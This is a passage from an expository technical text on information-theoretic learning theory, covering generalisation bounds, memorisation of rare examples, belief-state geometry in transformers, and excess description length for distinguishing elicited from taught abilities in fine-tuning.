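The first example is learning a threshold, where each training example is a number from a list of N possibilities and its label depends on whether the number lies above or below an unknown cut-off. Although this is one of the easiest tasks in learning theory, Bassily and colleagues proved that, for some source, a learner given n training examples must reveal at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits, which grows without limit as the list gets longer. The proof assumes that the learner always outputs a cut-off that fits all its training data. If the distribution of the numbers is known in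 advance, a learner can succeed while revealing an amount of information that doesn't depend on N. The proven minimum is also tiny for any realistic list. For 64-bit numbers, log log N is 6 before dividing by n².

Livni's *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) dropped the assumptions about how the learner works. In its task, each example z is a list of d numbers, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the learner looks for the point w of length at most 1 with the smallest average squared distance to the examples. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on d. But for every accurate learner there is a source for which I(w;D) grows in proportion to d, so the mutual-information bound is useless when d is large enough.

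The gap between training loss and held-out loss in this task is small for every w, even one whose digits encode the whole training set. For each w, the squared distance is a constant minus 2w·z, so the two losses differ by at most twice the distance between the sample mean and the source mean. With 10,000 examples, that is at most 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. A model can therefore contain any amount of information about its examples without having a large gap.

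However, the theorem guarantees little unless d is very large. For learners whose excess loss falls as 1/√n, the proven amount is about d/n^3.5 bits. With 1,000 examples, this is more than one bit only if d exceeds about 30 billion, ignoring constants.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to CMI, which can't grow just because each example has many digits. In a similar task, about 1/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best possible loss, and every learner that does so has a CMI of the same order for some source. At the smallest sufficient sample size, the CMI bound on the gap is therefore a constant, although the learner's excess loss is at most ε. This proof needs d to be at least about n² ln n, or 7 million for 1,000 examples, again ignoring constants.

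The learner has only its examples from which to find the direction of the source's average, so its output leans towards each of them. In high dimensions, this lean is easy to detect. Suppose the model is the plain average of 100 examples, each with a million coordinates that are 0.001 or −0.001 with equal probability. Multiplying the model by one of its training examples, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products gives about 0.01. A fresh example gives 0 on average, with a typical deviation of 0.0001. Attias and colleagues prove that an attacker can identify a constant fraction of the training examples of any learner that uses as few examples as possible.

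Additional data can make the bound useful. A learner that needs 100 examples for an accuracy of 0.1 can receive 10,000 and ignore all but 100 of them. Its CMI stays at about 100 bits, and the guaranteed gap falls to roughly 0.1, but this guarantee requires a hundred times more data than the learner needs.

### Memorising rare cases

The opposing results also concern error rather than the gap between training and held-out loss. A learner that ignores its data has no gap, but its held-out loss is as bad as its training loss. According to *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), Vitaly Feldman showed in 2020 that when data come from many small groups, accuracy on the rare ones depends on how well the learner fits groups that appear only once in the training set.

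Suppose there are 1,000 equally common groups, each with its own arbitrary yes/no label, and the training set has 1,000 examples. About 37% of the groups don't appear in the training set, and another 37% appear exactly once. A learner can treat the groups in three ways, and it guesses the label of any group it has stored nothing about.

| What the learner stores | Training error | Held-out error | Gap |
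|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Labels of groups seen at least twice | 18% | 37% | 18 points |
| Every label it has seen | 0% | 18% | 18 points |

Storing the single cases halves the held-out error but does not change the generalisation gap. The first learner has the smallest gap despite having the highest held-out error.

Real data also contain groups so rare that they will never come up again, and storing their labels is useless. But one example doesn't show how common its group is, so to capture the useful single cases, a learner has to store the useless ones too.

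### When irrelevant detail is necessary

Storing a label takes only a few bits, but Brown and colleagues proved a much stronger result, in which accurate learners must store nearly whole examples, even though most of their content is irrelevant to the task.

In one learning task, each example is a string of d bits from one of many clusters. Each cluster fixes the values at a few positions, and the other bits are uniformly random. The learner gets about one string per cluster and then has to name the cluster of a new string. Only the fixed positions help identify the cluster, but a single string doesn't show which positions are fixed.

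Brown and colleagues analyse a hard case in which, with 1,000 clusters and strings of 10,000 bits, each cluster has about 350 fixed positions. A new string agrees with the stored string from its own cluster at about 5,175 positions. It agrees with a string from another cluster at about 5,000, give or take 50, and the closest of the 999 wrong strings typically agrees at about 5,160. The margin is so small that the learner can't discard many positions, although about 96% of them are noise. Brown and colleagues prove that, in tasks like this, the information a near-optimal learner holds about its particular examples is at least a constant fraction of all the bits in the training set.

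The other task is an abstract version of predicting text. Each group has a hidden string of random bits. The learner sees the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, and must then predict the bit that follows another beginning of the same string. Any bit it has seen could be the answer, so it needs to remember all of them. In the noiseless version with a single group, a learner whose error is within one percentage point of the best possible must retain at least 86% of the bits it saw, on average.

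The proofs assume that:

- the learner's error is close to the best possible for its sample size;
- the learner doesn't know the source in advance;
- the sample is small enough that many groups appear only once;
- the groups are independent of each other.

Brown and colleagues think weaker versions would still hold without the last assumption, as long as useful and irrelevant details are mixed together and the learner can't tell them apart. They also ran simple attacks on classifiers trained on artificial data of the first kind, and recovered, on average, over 97% of the bits of examples that were alone in their cluster.

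How far these results apply depends mostly on the sample size. If the learner had many strings from each cluster, it could work out the fixed positions and list 17 of them per cluster, enough to keep the chance of a false match below 1%. That model would take about 240,000 bits, compared with 10 million bits for the original training set of 1,000 strings. Memorisation in these tasks therefore compensates for a lack of data.

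In such tasks, a method that limits the information in a model must therefore lose accuracy while data are scarce. Such methods include strong compression and differential privacy, a family of training methods that limit how much any single example can affect the result. They lose accuracy on the rare groups and leave out the details most likely to identify someone.

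## What the captured information says about what a model has learned

The number of bits a model has captured limits how far it can overfit, but you can't tell from it what those bits describe. A thousand bits could describe a piece of English grammar or thirty ten-digit telephone numbers. Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited computing power often has to learn more than the rules its source follows, so knowing those rules may not be enough to work out what the model has learned.

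### Structure that the source never used

They build on an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name before a mystery novel reveals it must have worked out the answer from the clues. The novelist didn't have to, because they could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues.

In one experiment, the hidden fact was part of the input to rule 30, one of the cellular automata described earlier. The source picked a random row of 32 cells and applied the rule four times. A transformer was given the starting row with the first h cells missing, where h ranged from 0 to 5, and was trained to predict the final row. Its loss fell to h bits per row, which is the minimum, because the missing cells are h random bits and the final row reveals them all. The training compute needed to reach this minimum grew exponentially with h. This is consistent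 with a network that tries all 2^h possible starting rows and discards those that conflict with the cells revealed so far. Epiplexity, the length of the best model under a time limit, also rose with h.

As in the earlier experiments with automata, that rise reflects what is hard for transformers to learn more than what the task requires. With five cells missing, a program of a few lines could test all 32 possible starting rows in far less time than the network takes. That program would still need a search, which the source does not contain.

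Another experiment used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight. Each sequence had its own random table, with a column for each symbol that gave the probabilities of what comes next. The network saw the table with h of the eight columns missing, followed by the sequence. When a symbol's column was visible, the network could make the best prediction by reading that column. When the column was missing, the network had to count what had followed that symbol so far. The final loss matched what a predictor would achieve by doing both, and the networks learned to read the table before they learned to count.

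Epiplexity was highest when some columns were missing and others visible, because the network then needed both methods. The sequences were hardest to predict when all eight columns were missing, but counting was enough. The source has the whole table, so it generates the sequences without counting.

The general reason is that a source only has to produce one output, while a predictor has to assign a probability to any output it meets, whatever hidden values lie behind it. A variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, trains a separate network, the encoder, to guess the hidden values behind each training example. Someone who only wants to generate new examples can discard the encoder. With unlimited time, a predictor can search through the hidden values, which adds only a constant to its length. Finzi and colleagues think it likely that under a time limit the best predictor can be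 longer than the source by any amount, but they haven't proved it.

### When more computing power means less structure

A predictor may also need extra structure because it doesn't have time to follow the source's steps. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells evolves under a simple rule and produces patterns that move and collide. An observer who can't apply the rule thousands of times can still make rough predictions by recognising the patterns and learning what happens when they collide. The patterns and their collisions need a longer description than the rule.

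Finzi and colleagues turn this into a definition of emergence that compares two observers, one with much less time than the other. A system is emergent if both need about the same amount of structure to predict one step, but the one with less time needs more and more extra structure to predict many steps as the system grows. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition.

The expected pattern did appear in rule 54, which also produces moving patterns. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly. Others wrote out every fourth row on the way, and these extra rows counted towards both the computing time and the code length. As the budget grew, the epiplexity of the best direct predictor rose. Above a certain budget, writing out the rows gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. The networks that wrote out every fourth row had probably learned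 the rule itself. Networks that wrote out only two, four or eight rows had no advantage, probably because each jump was still too long.

A fall in captured information can therefore mean that a model has found a better explanation. Finzi and colleagues interpret the direct predictors as tracking moving patterns, but the code lengths alone can't confirm this. They consider rule 54 unusual and expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data.

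### Belief states in the activations

Looking inside a network can show which structure it has learned. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, did this for sources whose hidden workings they knew. One of their examples is a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle, and a predictor that starts in the middle doesn't know the current position. The best it can do is keep a belief state, which gives the probability of each position, and update it after every token:

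$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the list of probabilities and x is the new token. The entry in row i and column j of T^(x) is the probability that a source in state i produces x and moves to state j. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

At the start, each position has a probability of 1/3. After a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that the random digit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is also 1, it must be the random digit, so the fixed 0 comes next. The source has three states, but its predictor can pass through seven belief states. Some of these give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For example, after 01 the random digit is certain to come next, while after 10 the position is uncertain, but in both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0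 or 1.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on data from a source with three hidden states, whose belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct belief states, and the same fractal appeared, emerging gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting.

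A second source produced two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). Training the network to predict the next token had therefore made it store information about later tokens too. The full pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, not in the last layer alone, which can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. According to *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), recurrent neural networks, an older design, also contain belief states in this linear form.

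These sources are tiny compared with English. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real text by having an existing language model write about 102 million tokens. At each token, Jerpelea nudged the model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The choice of direction was the hidden variable, which stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million weights on the text alone.

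The nudges supplied only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence per token, an amount easy to overlook in a total code length. Even so, a linear map from the new network's activations identified the current direction 57.7% of the time. Guessing would score 12.5%, and an ideal observer that knew the writing model and the ring scored 76.2%. The activations also reflected the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight directions in a circle, the true order fitted the average activations best. That order did not stand out in a network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any direction.

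A linear map shows that the activations contain a belief state in an easily readable form, but it does not by itself show how the network uses that state.

### Does more structure transfer better?

Finzi and colleagues tested whether networks that have captured more structure do better on new tasks, using the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves followed by the final board, and the other gave the board first. Working out the final board from the moves is simple, but inferring the moves from the board is much harder. With enough computing power, putting the board first led to a higher loss and a higher epiplexity. With little computing power, the difference disappeared, probably because the networks had learned only surface statistics.

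They then fine-tuned networks of 10 million weights on 50,000 examples of each of two tasks. On hard chess puzzles, where the network had to find the right moves, the two formats gave about the same accuracy. On position evaluation, where it had to sort boards into nine classes from losing to winning, the network trained with the board first was clearly more accurate.

Because the games were the same, this is better evidence than a comparison of different data sets. However, the evaluation examples gave a board and then the answer, which resembles the board-first training format. The other network had only written boards at the end of a game and had never had to predict moves from one. What a network learns from practice at reading boards is also structure, but no one could have predicted from a count of bits which task it would help.

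The data selection result has a similar weakness. The original experiments on ADO, the method that favours text on which the loss is falling quickly, used models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 125 billion tokens of the Pile. ADO gave better results than ordinary sampling on a set of seven tasks and lower loss on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the ADO model also had a higher epiplexity. But they used the loss-curve estimate, which adds up how far the loss falls, so a method that favours text with falling loss should score well on it almost automatically. The comparison doesn't show that the extra structure caused the better results, since ADO also changed the training text.

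Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular task. A secret key shared by every string in a data set counts as structure, but learning it would not help with any other task. The chess formats differed in both the amount and the kind of structure, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the amount.

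### Teaching a skill or eliciting it

Fine-tuning can improve a model by teaching it something new or by eliciting an ability it already had. Accuracy before fine-tuning may not distinguish the two, because a model that can't do a task and one that hasn't recognised the task can both score zero. The difference matters for safety because, as the 2026 paper *Bits That Count* points out, a model that already has a dangerous ability poses a very different risk from one that doesn't.

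Donoway and colleagues propose using excess description length (EDL) to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability from fine-tuning that teaches one. EDL is the loss accumulated during training beyond what the final model would incur on fresh examples. When fine-tuning elicits an ability, they expect total EDL to be small and EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows. When fine-tuning teaches an ability, they expect total EDL to be large and EDL per example to rise at first.

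The table shows why by comparing three imaginary learners. The first has to learn the 1,000 unrelated facts from the earlier example, at 10 bits each. The second already knows 1,024 tasks, so it loses 10 bits on the first example, which identifies the task, and nothing afterwards. The third has the smooth loss curve used earlier, 2 + 8/√i bits on example i.

| Training examples | 1,000 new facts | Choosing a known task | Smooth loss curve |
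|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 1,800 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Total EDL after 10,000 (bits) | about 10,000 | 10 | 790 |

Every row except the last gives EDL in bits per example. The first learner's EDL per example rises until it has seen most of the facts. The learner with the smooth curve may be learning everything from scratch, yet its EDL per example falls from the start, as it would in elicitation. So a fall is only weak evidence of elicitation, though a rise is good evidence of teaching. Total EDL is more informative, but a low total could also come from learning a simple new skill.

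Donoway and colleagues report both patterns on arithmetic and reasoning tasks in experiments on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models with 1 to 14 billion weights. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large share of its best performance when it already has the ability.

### Bits per trainable parameter

Elicitation and teaching also differ in how many parameters fine-tuning has to change. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, saves computing power by freezing the model and training a small set of added weights called an adapter. Donoway and colleagues found that adapters start to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trainable parameter exceeds a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. An elicitation task with an EDL of 100 bits would therefore need an adapter of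 at least 1,000 to 10,000 parameters, while a teaching task with an EDL of 100,000 bits would need at most about 100,000.

Donoway and colleagues explain the limit as a lack of room for the information. That could be right for teaching, but it is hard to see why a parameter would run out of room in elicitation at a hundredth as many bits as in teaching. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that full fine-tuning on random tokens stored 3.95 bits per parameter, far above the elicitation threshold. Perhaps a small adapter has too few ways to reach the ability the model already has. Donoway and colleagues regard the theoretical basis of the thresholds as an open question.

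*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* directly limited the number of trained parameters. Training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters hold only 3,200 bits, so the improvement they produced must have relied heavily on the frozen weights.

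The most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues taught models multiplication written with operator signs, then fine-tuned them on a task that had previously behaved like teaching. The task now behaved like elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experimenters knew the skill was present because they had taught it. In an ordinary model nobody knows this in advance, so a low EDL has to serve as the evidence.

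### Probing representations by code length

The same reasoning applies to a network's activations. A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from another model's activations. Voita and Titov (2020) measure the code length of the labels instead of only the probe's accuracy, and split that length into a part for the probe and a part for the data. Donoway and colleagues name this method, probing with minimum description length, as a forerunner of EDL.

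Suppose the labels cover many occurrences of 1,000 different words, half of them nouns. If a single direction in the activations separates nouns from other words, a probe might find it with a code length of about 50 bits. If the activations only identify each word, the probe has to learn the answers one word at a time, which takes 1,000 bits. With enough labels, both probes reach full accuracy, so only the code length shows that the first set of activations already contained the distinction in a usable form, while the second probe learned most of the distinction from the labels.

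### EDL is not a measure of understanding

Donoway and colleagues warn that EDL measures information statistically, not semantically. A high value means that fine-tuning greatly improved the model's predictions, which could come from a grasp of the task or from a superficial regularity that also holds in the test data. A model that understood a subject thoroughly before fine-tuning could have a low EDL on it, and a model that learned nothing would too. Models with similar EDL may also have very different internal representations.
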